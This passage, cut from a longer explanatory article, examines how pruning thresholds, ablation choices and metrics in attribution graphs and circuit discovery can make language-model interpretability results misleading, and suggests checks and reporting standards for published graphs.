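| F | 0.4 | 0.60 | −1 |
| G | 0.4 | 0.80 | +1 |
| T | 0.2 | 0.90 | −0.5 |
| H | 0.2 | 1.00 | −0.5 |

At the default threshold of 0.80, the software keeps S, F and G but removes T, which supplies the logit's entire net value of 0.5.

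A careful reader could still notice that the edges from F and G have opposite signs. The cancellation is harder to see if the opposing effect is spread over several features. Suppose S feeds only F, which adds 1 to the logit, and five other features, which each subtract 0.2. S again has no net effect. At a threshold of 0.80, the software keeps S, F and one of the five. The visible edges to the logit add up to +0.8, so S looks like a cause of the answer.

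Setting negative edges to zero, the variant that Ameisen and colleagues mention, would make this worse. The features that lower the logit would have no influence through those edges, so pruning would remove every sign of the cancellation.

Keeping the signs isn't an easy fix either, because S would then score 0 and pruning would leave F and G without a visible cause. Ameisen and colleagues also argue that a mechanism can be worth identifying even if the output doesn't strictly need it. Unsigned influence is a reasonable measure of how involved a node is, but not of how much the answer depends on it.

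It is unclear how often cancellation matters in real graphs. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another with how much ablating the first changed the second, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. Such a high correlation would be unlikely if most paths cancelled out, but there could still be many exceptions.

### Six nodes or 150

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a small graph can mislead. The researchers pruned graphs for the same prediction in two ways. The nodes in these graphs are pieces of the model's weights instead of transcoder features. To get them, the researchers split each weight matrix of a small language model (four layers, 67 million parameters) into a sum of very simple matrices called *subcomponents*. Most prompts activate hundreds of these.

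On the prompt "The princess lost", the model gives the next word "her" a probability of 0.586. To find the subcomponents responsible, the software gives each one a *causal importance* and tries to make these values as small as possible while "her" stays likely. The two methods differ in how they test whether "her" is still likely:

- Ordinary pruning uses the importances directly as a mask, so all the unimportant subcomponents are off at the same time.
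- Adversarial pruning allows the unimportant subcomponents to be on, off or partly on in any combination. The software tries random combinations and also searches for the ones that do the most damage.

Ordinary pruning left six subcomponents and adversarial pruning left 150. Bushnaq and colleagues then tested both graphs under each kind of ablation:

| State of the other subcomponents | Probability of "her", 150 subcomponents | Probability of "her", 6 subcomponents |
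|---|---|---|
| All off | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| Partly off at random | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| Most damaging combination found | 0.443 | below 0.0005 |

The six subcomponents form two paths that are easy to understand. One carries the information that a princess is female from "princess" to the position of "lost". The other responds to the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. The six even produce "her" when the prompt begins with "The lady" instead of "The princess". A reader could easily conclude that the model does the task this way.

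The last row of the table contradicts this. The six subcomponents are enough to make "her" likely, but they can't suppress other paths that lead to different words. Suppose some subcomponents promote "his" and others suppress that effect. Ordinary pruning switches off both groups, so the suppressing group seems unnecessary. If an adversary switches off only that group, the prediction fails. Bushnaq and colleagues call the small graph unfaithful to the mechanism because it treats subcomponents that the model needs as unimportant.

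The six subcomponents correspond almost exactly to the strongest parts of the two main paths in the larger graph, so the error is to treat these subcomponents as the whole mechanism.

The results for "The prince lost" were similar, with 160 subcomponents after adversarial pruning and six after ordinary pruning. Four of the six were on the path from "prince", and they seemed less specific to gender than their counterparts in the princess graph. When the researchers ran the princess prompt with only these six subcomponents, the model predicted "his". They suggest that the model may default to a male pronoun unless something contradicts it. Someone who saw only the small graph for the prince might instead assume that the model detects a man in the sentence.

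A third prompt, "< u , v", shows how the ordinary test can make a component look unimportant when the model relies on it. The model predicts a closing bracket with a probability of 0.547. Removing the graph's layer 1 attention output subcomponents at the last position from the full model lowered the probability to 0.015. Removing them from the adversarially pruned graph had a similar effect under adversarial ablation. But in the ordinary test, which turns off all the unimportant subcomponents, the probability stayed at about 1 when they were removed.

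Some of the comparison is less convincing. The researchers penalised size about 11 times as heavily in ordinary pruning as in adversarial pruning for the princess prompt, and 20 times as heavily for the prince prompt. Part of the difference between six and 150 subcomponents may therefore come from this setting. Small graphs also often do better than the model, which the researchers take as a sign of unfaithfulness. But the graph with 150 subcomponents does better than the model too, reaching 1.000 when everything else is off.

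The adversarial test is also very strict, since the most damaging combination may never occur when the model runs normally. Pruning could keep a subcomponent because it protects against such a combination, even if it does little on the actual prompt. Even the larger graph falls to 0.443, which Bushnaq and colleagues take as a sign that it still lacks part of the computation.

They expect the same problem wherever researchers select nodes by masking without an adversary. This would include edge pruning, the slower of the two methods that Gu and colleagues combined for the name task. The concern applies less directly to attribution graphs, because the software ranks their nodes by influence instead of learning a mask.

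### Many circuits pass the same test

A circuit that reproduces a model's output may not be the mechanism the model uses, because other circuits may reproduce the output equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation *identifiable* if it is the only one that meets the chosen standard, and tests whether explanations are identifiable in networks small enough to check a huge number of candidates.

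One network computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Different algorithms can produce this output. A network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. It could also check separately for the case where only the first input is 1 and the case where only the second is, and output 1 if either holds.

The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers tried every possible way of removing nodes and edges, and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates. When the researchers instead started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for parts that behaved like them, they found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

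They repeated this with simple logic functions and different layer sizes. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had exactly one interpretation of exactly one circuit. Networks trained on several functions at once had fewer explanations, but the decline was no longer significant beyond four functions.

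They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

The 85 circuits don't necessarily represent 85 different mechanisms, because a circuit that still works with one extra edge counts as two. In the experiments with different layer sizes, the researchers skipped the denser circuits, so those totals are too low. They also acknowledge that tiny networks may not be a good guide to language models.

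In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in GPT-2. They searched for a circuit for the name task that works when every other edge is set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing edges. The first circuit had 1,158 edges and the second had 1,289. Both chose the right name every time, although they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1 per cent of the distinct edges in the two circuits. The researchers call this overlap close to chance, but two random selections of these sizes would share only about 46 edges.

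They conclude that each circuit is one valid way of doing the task and that neither is *the* mechanism. They think the circuits, unlike backups, exist side by side during normal operation.

The reported numbers leave room for doubt about that last claim. Removing only the first circuit's edges lowered accuracy to 46 per cent, about what guessing would give. The rest of the model still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges, plus about 30,000 others. Either the 96 edges that the two circuits share are essential, or the other edges interfere. The search also favoured circuits whose removal would break the task, so this failure is partly by design. In any case, the second circuit's success in isolation doesn't show that the intact model relies on it.

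A smaller search suggests that alternatives exist even within one group of neurons. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave three small language models two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. Replacing the activations of 12 selected neurons with their values from the first step alone often changed the answer from Scar to Simba. Doing the same with 12 random neurons never did.

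A group of 12 neurons has 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. In one model, four neurons were enough to make Simba more likely than Scar. For some questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the model's preferred answer. This was true of 3 of the 10 questions where the full group changed the answer in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. Such pairs were more common when the model was less sure of its answer, although Yavuz chose the cut-off for that comparison after seeing some of the results.

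Having several explanations isn't always a problem. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that interpretations have to depend on the chosen level of detail. "The model finds the state, then its capital" and a list of 50 features can both correctly describe the same computation. Méloux and colleagues therefore hold the level of detail fixed and count only explanations that conflict, either because they propose different algorithms or because they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. They add that someone who only wants to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation. But a reader who wants to know which path the model used needs to rule out the alternatives.

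### Components that matter for everything

A component can also be prominent because the model needs it for almost every task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used two attribution methods to look for circuits for six tasks in five language models. When the nodes were attention heads and whole MLPs, removing a task's circuit usually hurt accuracy more than removing a random set of the same size. That result alone makes the circuit look like the task's mechanism.

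But removing a different task's circuit did almost as much damage, only 0.7 percentage points less with one method and 5.4 points less with the other. The circuits shared many MLPs, so a drawing of the addition circuit would mostly show components that the model also needs for choosing a name.

The choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical. The circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

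Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific to their task, but they varied from one example to the next. Neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4 per cent of a typical example's circuit. A graph of one prompt may therefore be accurate for that prompt but a poor guide to how the model does the task in general.

Yavuz describes a group of neurons that would be especially easy to misread as containing a model's knowledge of capitals. Qwen3-0.6B had to choose the capital of a country from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the selected neurons' values with those from questions about other countries barely changed the answer, because the values were nearly the same for every question. The model depends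 on these neurons, but there is no evidence that they carry information about particular capitals.

### What people select and group

After the software prunes an attribution graph, researchers filter it again by hand. They pick the part they find most interesting, merge related features into groups, and draw the result as a simplified diagram.

Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams explain because the diagrams often omit "boring" but necessary parts. A diagram without those parts could fail a sufficiency test even if every arrow in it were correct. Li and Subramani's findings support leaving out parts that are the same for every task, since those parts reveal little about any particular task.

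The pruned diagram can look complete, and a reader can't tell whether it explains most of the behaviour or a small part of it. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that researchers could compare graphs for a family of prompts, leave out the features common to all of them, and measure what is lost. Researchers would then at least be using a rule, rather than personal judgement, to decide which features are boring.

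Grouping also involves judgement. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes group features that are active in similar contexts, and sometimes features with similar effects or edges, depending on the claim they want to make about the mechanism. This is a sensible way to illustrate a claim, but it means the groups aren't independent evidence for it. The researchers didn't measure how coherent the groups are and left readers to judge.

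In the graph for the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one box groups features for the name "Michael", for the full name and for other celebrities, along with a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. The diagram shows a simple path from this group through basketball features to the answer. The group does seem to matter, since suppressing it had a large effect on the answer, but "the model recognises Michael Jordan" is a much simpler description than the features support.

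Grouping features can even suggest a path that doesn't exist. Suppose A feeds feature f1 and feature f2 feeds B, but f1 and f2 have no connection, so there is no path from A to B. If a researcher puts f1 and f2 in one box, the diagram shows an arrow from A to the box and one from the box to B. Both arrows are correct, but together they falsely suggest a path from A to B. Ameisen and colleagues generally want the features in a group to promote one another, which would prevent this error if f1 promotes f2. A reader can check whether the features connect by opening the group in the interactive graph.

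A wrong label can also make a graph suggest the wrong mechanism. When Ameisen and colleagues studied addition, they could check features against all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that a feature they had labeled as representing a sum ending in 5 was actually for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. With the wrong label, a diagram would show the model arriving at the last digit a step too early. Most topics don't allow such a check, and the researchers describe their published accounts as "simplified stories" of an already limited understanding.

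### Counting small patterns

Counting small patterns in many graphs avoids some of this personal judgement. In a *feedforward loop*, A affects C both directly and through B, as Dallas affects Austin both directly and through Texas. If attribution graphs contain many more of these loops than random graphs do, the loops may be a basic building block of the model's computation.

Whether a pattern of edges seems more common than chance depends on which random graphs the analyst compares against. A common method is to rewire the edges at random while keeping the number of edges into and out of each node. If the analyst starts from a pruned attribution graph, this method rewires only the edges that survived, and the comparison graphs never go through pruning themselves. Such counts do find a surplus of feedforward loops, but the analyst can't tell from them how much of it comes from the model and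 how much from pruning.

Pruning could well increase the share of feedforward loops in a graph. Suppose a direct edge to the logit gives a source node an influence of 0.1, and so does an indirect path through one other node. A source node with both has an influence of 0.2. A cut-off of 0.15 would remove every source node that has only one of the two routes, so all the remaining ones would be part of a feedforward loop, however rare such loops were in the full graph. Keeping each node's number of edges the same in the comparison graphs may correct for some of this, but measuring how much would require pruning those graphs as well. A fairer test would shuffle the edge weights of the full graph, prune the result at the same cut-off, and then count the loops.

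Similar features could also produce loops without any design. If a Copenhagen feature in one layer promotes a similar one in the next, and that one promotes a third, the first will probably promote the third directly too, much as correlated brain regions tend to form triangles. The loop's edges would be real, but treating it as a separate discovery would be a mistake. A count of loops that ignores the signs of edges also can't show whether a shortcut reinforces the longer path or cancels it.

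### Are any of the edges false?

Pruning only removes edges, so any false edge in a pruned graph must come from the substitute model on which the attribution graph is based. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both the substitute and the original model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised error was already about 0.4, and the differences grew considerably over further layers. This is a reason to be more cautious about edges that span many layers, but it doesn't show which edges are false or how many.

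The evidence for false prominence is stronger. Li and Subramani and Yavuz both found components that looked like the mechanism of a particular task but were important for more general reasons. Neither studied influence scores in attribution graphs, so the evidence for those graphs is mainly the arithmetic of cancelling paths and the correlation between influence scores and ablation effects, which is well below 1.

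The error with the best evidence is mistaking a real path for the whole mechanism. The six subcomponents for "her" reproduced the answer and were among the most important parts of the larger graph, yet the prediction collapsed when the software chose which other subcomponents to switch off. That result comes from a few prompts and one small model. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't run the same test on graphs pruned by influence, so it is still unknown how often the default threshold of 80 per cent leaves a path that looks complete but isn't.

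## How can a reader tell a solid path from an artefact of the threshold?

The easiest way to check a path in an attribution graph is to prune the raw graph again at other thresholds and see whether the path is still there, as some neuroscientists do with brain networks.

### Pruning one graph many times

Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, turned this check into a score. The software prunes one attribution graph under B different settings, each with its own node threshold and edge threshold. The score of an edge e is the share of settings under which it survives:

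s(e) = (number of settings that keep e) / B

Edges with a score of 1 form the consensus circuit, or "core". Parekh calls edges that survive at least half of the settings "contingent" and the rest "noise". The procedure added only 5.5 per cent to the time needed to compute a graph.

The nine-node example from the section on pruning, with one strong feature F and five identical weaker ones, g1 to g5, shows how this score can mislead. Pruning at three node thresholds gives these scores:

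| Edge to the logit from | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | kept | kept | kept | 1 |
| g1 | kept | kept | kept | 1 |
| g2 and g3 | removed | kept | kept | 0.67 |
| g4 | removed | removed | kept | 0.33 |
| g5 | removed | removed | removed | 0 |

The five g features do the same thing, but one is in the core, two are contingent, one is noise and one never appears. F survives at every threshold but outranks the g features combined only at the first two, so it is worth checking both the edge and the conclusion at each threshold.

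The core in this example is the graph at 0.80. When the settings are *nested*, meaning that each graph contains all the smaller ones, the core always matches the graph from a single setting. With three nested settings, Parekh's consensus matched a single setting on all 50 prompts for Gemma-2-2B and all 20 for Llama-3.2-1B. To avoid this, Parekh moves the node and edge thresholds in opposite directions. A node threshold of 0.6 with an edge threshold of 0.99 keeps few nodes but most of the edges between them, while 0.9 with 0.95 keeps more nodes and a smaller share of their edges. With nine such settings, the consensus matched a single setting on only 8 Gemma prompts and no Llama prompts.

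These nine graphs differed a lot. Their average *Jaccard index*, the number of edges two graphs share divided by the number that appear in either, was 0.33 for Gemma and 0.35 for Llama. If two graphs have 600 edges each, an index of 0.33 means they share about 300. But Parekh chose opposed settings so that the graphs would differ. Two researchers who prune at 0.80 and 0.85 would probably get much more similar graphs.

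Parekh then compared the consensus with equally large sets of edges from the *union*, which contains every edge that survived at least one setting. For each set, Parekh measured "influence retained", defined as the total absolute weight of the chosen edges divided by that of the full graph.

| Model and settings | Influence retained | Beat top edges by influence | Beat random edges |
|---|---|---|---|
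| Gemma, 3 nested | 0.817 | 50 of 50 | 37 of 50 |
| Gemma, 5 opposed | 0.822 | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Gemma, 9 opposed | 0.808 | 47 of 50 | 37 of 50 |
| Llama, 3 nested | 0.886 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Llama, 5 opposed | 0.883 | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Llama, 9 opposed | 0.892 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

With five settings, the consensus failed to beat random edges on 30 of the 50 Gemma prompts. That is very odd, because edges that survived every setting in a larger grid had about 70 times the mean influence of edges that survived only one. The figures for three settings don't fit the paper's definition either, because the 625 core edges retain 78 per cent of the influence and the contingent edges carry another 45 per cent, a total of 123 per cent. The experiments may have used a different measure from the one in the paper, so these win rates are weak evidence for or against the method.

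Parekh's patching experiment is more useful. On 20 prompts, Parekh replaced the activations of the consensus circuit's nodes with those from a prompt with a different answer, and measured how far the output shifted towards that answer. The shift was 19.4 for the consensus nodes, 6.8 for random nodes and 1.6 for nodes with similar influence. Replacing all the nodes in the union gave a shift of 34.2, so replacing the consensus nodes alone produced 57 per cent of that shift.

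These nodes clearly matter to the model. But replacing a node changes everything it sends out, so the experiment can't show that any particular edge is real. The experiment also seems to have used the three nested settings, because the appendix lists the same difference of 17.8 between consensus and matched nodes in a table for three settings. If so, Parekh tested the smallest of three ordinary pruned graphs, and the other two settings contributed nothing to the consensus.

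Across edges, the rank correlation between the survival score and the effect of ablation was only 0.29. A weak correlation is unsurprising because all the settings prune the same graph. A strong edge that exists only in the substitute model will survive every setting, and no setting can recover a mechanism that the graph never contained. An edge with a high score doesn't depend on the analyst's choice among the settings tried, but the model may still not use it.

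### Measuring circuits of every size

Researchers can also avoid relying on one threshold by measuring how well circuits of many sizes reproduce the model's behaviour. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, do this for circuits of attention heads and MLPs. They replace everything outside a circuit C with its values from an altered prompt and compute the circuit's faithfulness:

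f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

Here m is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the answer to the altered prompt, N is the full model, and ∅ is the empty circuit, in which every component is replaced. Suppose m is 4 for the full model and −4 for the empty circuit. A circuit with an m of 2 then has a faithfulness of (2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.75.

The benchmark measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model's edges to all of them, and computes two scores from the resulting curve. The first is the area under the curve, which is higher for circuits that do the task well. It can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out components that hurt the model's performance. The second is the area between the curve and 1, which measures how far the circuits are from behaving like the model, with 0 being a perfect match.

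The distance score depends mostly on circuits that nobody could read. Half of the area comes from circuits with more than half of the edges, and only 1 per cent comes from circuits with up to 1 per cent of the edges. In GPT-2 small, which has about 32,000 edges, 1 per cent is still 320. Suppose two methods produce these results:

| Share of edges in the circuit | Faithfulness, method A | Faithfulness, method B |
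|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 per cent | 0 | 0.95 |
| 2 to 50 per cent | 1 | 0.95 |
| 100 per cent | 1 | 1 |
| **Distance score** | **0.014** | **0.037** |

Method A wins on total area, although its circuits of up to 320 edges don't work and method B has a good circuit with only 32 edges. The random circuits in the benchmark scored about 0.7 to 0.75, and a method whose circuits do nothing until they contain the whole model would score 0.75. For someone who wants a readable graph, the left end of the curve, where the circuits are small, is therefore a better guide than the total area.

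*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) raises another objection to the distance score. If a method correctly finds a component that pushes strongly towards the wrong answer, the component's large absolute score brings it into the circuit early. Faithfulness then falls, so the method gets a worse distance score even though it identified the component correctly.

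Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit, to check directly whether methods rank the circuit's edges above the others. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the best method scored 0.81. Testing every edge separately by patching scored only 0.28, although it had one of the best distance scores for GPT-2 on the task of choosing the right name. They used fewer examples for this slow procedure, which may partly explain the low score. Even so, a method with good faithfulness on one model may not find the right edges in another.

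### Choosing edges that are stable

The benchmark's best general method was *EAP-IG*, edge attribution patching with gradients averaged over several points between the original and the altered prompt. Averaging helps it detect backups. In the earlier example where either X or Y was enough, each would score about 0.5 instead of 0.

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept the EAP-IG scores but changed how to select edges from them:

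- They recomputed the scores on random resamples of the prompts and removed edges whose sign was uncertain. Across ten samples, 9.1 per cent of the edges in GPT-2 on the name task had positive scores in some and negative scores in others.
- They reserved a set share of the circuit for edges with positive scores, because selecting by absolute value alone often included too many negative ones.
- They used an optimisation program to find the connected circuit with the highest total score, instead of adding edges greedily from the output backwards.

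The gains were small and uneven. Combining the reserved share with the optimisation program improved the distance score over the greedy baseline in four of six tests, for example from 0.0308 to 0.0294 for GPT-2 on the name task. It worsened the score in the other two, including from 0.0658 to 0.0760 for Gemma on the same task. For the area under the curve, the researchers combined resampling with optimisation, which also helped in four of the six tests.

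*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results on hidden test questions for an entry that used all three changes. Its distance score for GPT-2 on the name task was 0.02, compared with 0.03 for ordinary EAP-IG. For Llama-3.1 on multiple-choice questions, it was 0.45, compared with 0.14. The second difference is large enough to take seriously, even though that test set had only 50 questions.

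On the validation data, resampling alone improved the area under the curve in all six tests, but it worsened the distance score from 0.041 to 0.097 for GPT-2 on the name task, and from 0.025 to 0.285 for Qwen-2.5. An edge that helps on some prompts and hurts on others may be a real part of how the model works, so removing it can make a circuit less like the model.

There is also a problem with how the researchers decide that a sign is certain. They compute the interval

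mean ± 1.96 × σ / √τ

where σ is the spread of an edge's average scores across the resamples and τ is the number of resamples. But σ already measures the uncertainty of the average, so dividing it by √τ makes the interval too narrow. With a mean of 0.5, a σ of 0.4 and ten resamples, their interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.75 and the edge looks safely positive. Without the division it runs from about −0.28 to 1.28. More resamples would make almost any edge look certain, even with no new prompts.

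The optimisation program was much better than greedy selection at finding edges with a high total score, but its circuits were hardly more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that the scores don't match the edges' true importance closely enough. If they are right, better selection can do little to make circuits more faithful until the scores improve.

Another entry to the shared task scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges, which would suit a reader who wants to know whether a particular path is real. On the name task, the method did well for GPT-2, with a distance score of 0.02, but worse for Qwen-2.5, with a score of 0.57.

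### Changing the prompts and the method

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits change when researchers repeat the search. They used EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, with three simple language tasks. They defined a circuit's error as the share of prompts on which its answer differs from the model's.

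| What changed | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| A random resample of the same prompts | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New prompts from the same generator | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Reworded prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Two circuits of 100 edges each share about 72 edges if their index is 0.561, and about 89 if it is 0.8. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8, over at least 100 resamples, as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, and the average circuit in their study falls well below that.

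Part of the variation comes from the model. When the researchers measured the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. For the faster estimates from edge attribution patching, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. Selection adds to the problem because, if the edges ranked 90th to 110th have almost equal scores, a slightly different set of prompts can change which of them are included in a circuit of 100 edges.

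An unstable circuit can still contain a stable path. The Jaccard index gives a swap between two borderline edges as much weight as the loss of the strongest edge, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted measure might reveal a stable core. A reader interested in one path can check how often the whole path appears across resamples. If a path has three edges that each survive independently in 90 per cent of resamples, the whole path survives in about 73 per cent.

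The choice of method can matter more than the choice of prompts. On a task where Llama completes a range of years, two settings of EAP-IG produced circuits of 28 and 10 edges that shared only three edges, a Jaccard index of 0.086. Both circuits disagreed with the model on about 20 per cent of prompts, so error rate is no basis for choosing between them. This fits the earlier finding that many circuits can pass the same test.

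The study's most extreme figure, an index of 0.071 between two circuits on the name task, is less informative. The circuits had only 9 and 6 edges and shared one. The larger one disagreed with the model on 69 per cent of the prompts, and the smaller ones did no better, so there was little reason to expect them to overlap. On a task about matching verbs to their subjects, the circuits overlapped much more, although their errors were also high.

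An attribution graph covers only one prompt, so the closest equivalent is to make graphs for similar prompts. A reader of the Dallas graph could replace Dallas with Houston, or reword the sentence, and see whether the path through Texas reappears. If it doesn't, the graph may still be right about the original prompt, but it is a poor basis for a general claim about how the model finds capitals.

The definition of ablation also affects the result. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-examined a well-known circuit for the name task. Other researchers had worked out the circuit by hand and reported that it recovered 87 per cent of GPT-2's preference for the right name. Miller and colleagues got results from below 0 to above 100 per cent, depending on whether they ablated nodes or edges, what replacement values they used, and whether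 they treated each position in the sentence separately.

The percentage of the full model's performance that a circuit recovers also depends on the order of the arithmetic. Suppose the full model scores the right name above the wrong one by 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit does so by 3 and 0.5. Averaging these margins first gives 1.75/2.05, or 85 per cent. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 500 per cent, which average 288. The original researchers averaged the margins first. Miller and colleagues found that the percentages for individual prompts varied enormously, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands, so a circuit can have a good average and still fail on many prompts.

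Some of this disagreement isn't an error, because different ablations measure different things. Setting a component to zero also removes information that is the same in every prompt, such as the position of each word. Replacing the component's value with its value from a similar prompt keeps that information. In a tiny model built to follow a known algorithm, one edge carried only positions, so it belonged to the correct circuit when ablation meant setting to zero but not when it meant replacement. A percentage therefore means very little without a description of the ablation.

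### Changing features in the model

An attribution graph predicts what will happen if a researcher changes a feature, and the researcher can test the prediction in the original model. Some of these predictions are almost certain to be right. In the first section, for example, the edge from a Texas feature to a "say Austin" feature had a weight of 2, which the software calculates with the attention patterns fixed.

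Suppose a researcher sets the Texas feature to zero, keeps the attention patterns fixed, and measures the input to the "say Austin" feature before any later MLP has reacted. Apart from small changes in the scaling factors, the input must fall by 2, because this repeats the calculation that gave the 2. It would fall by 2 even if the label "Texas" were wrong or the answer didn't depend on the feature.

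Ameisen and colleagues keep attention fixed in their interventions, which affects how to read the rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another and the effect of ablating it. Influence includes direct edges, so part of the agreement may follow from the way the graph is built. A separate figure for pairs of features with no direct edge would be more informative. A rank correlation also doesn't measure whether the effects have the right size, since it would stay the same if every effect were half as large as predicted.

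The main test of a path is whether the change has the predicted effect on the output after passing through the model's own MLPs. The result can differ from the graph's prediction because the transcoder only approximates those MLPs. Letting attention respond to the change as well makes the test stricter. If the effect then disappears, the path describes the model only under the artificial condition that attention is held fixed.

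A specific prediction is also a better test than a general one, because suppressing any important feature will probably make the right answer less likely. For the prompt "36+59=", Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, and Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The last digit was what the model would get by adding 9 and 9, and the tens digit was unchanged, as expected if separate paths handle the last digit and the rough size. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should then have given 92, from 6 and 6, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into such numbers.

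A graph also predicts where an intervention should have little effect. In the Michael Jordan graph, the features for the name and those for "sport" are on parallel paths. Suppressing either group affected the other much less than it affected the answer, which supports the claim that the paths are separate.

To test a whole path, a researcher can suppress its start and hold its middle at the original value. Suppose the Dallas graph gave these results:

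| Intervention | Logit for "Austin" |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Suppress the Dallas features | 4 |
| Suppress the Dallas features, hold the Texas features fixed | 7 |

Without Dallas, the logit falls by 6, and holding the Texas features in place halves that drop, so half of the effect passes through Texas and the rest takes another route. If the logit in the third row were also 4, the path through Texas would contribute nothing on this prompt, however prominent it looked.

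The way an intervention is done can make an effect look larger than it is. Ameisen and colleagues often set a feature to the negative of its original value instead of zero. In the Texas example, this would lower the target's input by 4, although the feature had contributed only 2. For some experiments they also chose the range of layers that had the largest effect on the answer. These choices are reasonable for testing whether a path can affect the output, but they overstate how much it contributed on the original run.

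It also matters what the researcher compares the result with. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, uses three controls for circuits in GPT-2 small: removing the circuit should destroy the behaviour, a random circuit of the same size should fail, and the circuit should contain the attention heads that earlier researchers identified. The circuits passed almost perfectly, but two of the controls are easy to pass:

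- A random circuit contains few complete paths. If it has 500 of the model's 32,000 edges, the chance that it includes a particular path of three edges is about 4 in a million.
- The circuits for new tasks had between 480 and 1,175 edges in a graph of 158 nodes. A circuit that large could include most of the model's heads, so finding the known ones in it proves little without a count of the others.

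A circuit for a different task is a stricter control than a random one, since it also contains complete paths and the components the model needs for every task. Khadka searched only among the 3,000 edges with the highest EAP-IG scores. For a task about documenting Python functions, all 3,000 together had a faithfulness of only 0.85 to 0.92, which was the upper limit for any circuit in the search.

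If suppressing a path has no effect, a backup may have taken over, so the researcher should also suppress the likely backup. If suppressing it has a large effect, the features may still carry no information about the particular question, like the neurons in the capitals example. Replacing the Texas features with California features is a better test than removing them, because the answer should then change to "Sacramento".

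### What a published graph should state

A reader can run few of these checks on a static picture, so whoever publishes the graph should provide the following information:

- **The settings.** These include the node and edge thresholds, the limit on the number of features, and whether the software keeps the node that crosses the threshold. "Default settings" isn't enough, because defaults differ between programs and may change.
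- **What the software removed.** This means the numbers of nodes and edges before and after pruning, and the visible share of the original input for the logit and for each node on the main path. The publisher should list the shares lost to pruning and to error nodes separately.
- **What changes at neighbouring settings.** For a graph pruned at 0.80, the publisher could prune again at 0.70, 0.90 and 0.95 and report whether the main path survives, whether a new path appears, and whether the order of the most important inputs changes. The raw graph should be available to anyone who wants to try other values.
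- **Which paths someone tested in the model.** For each test, the description should include the features changed, their new values, the layers, whether attention was fixed, and the size of the effect on the output. It should also include the tests that failed.

If the publisher claims that the path is typical of a task, the report should also include how many other prompts were tried, how often the whole path appeared, and the path's average and worst performance across those prompts.

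Simplified diagrams need the same care, because many readers will see only the diagram. A diagram could use solid arrows for connections tested in the model and dashed arrows for those inferred only from the graph. In the Dallas diagram, an arrow from Texas to "Austin" would be solid only if changing the Texas features had changed the model's answer.
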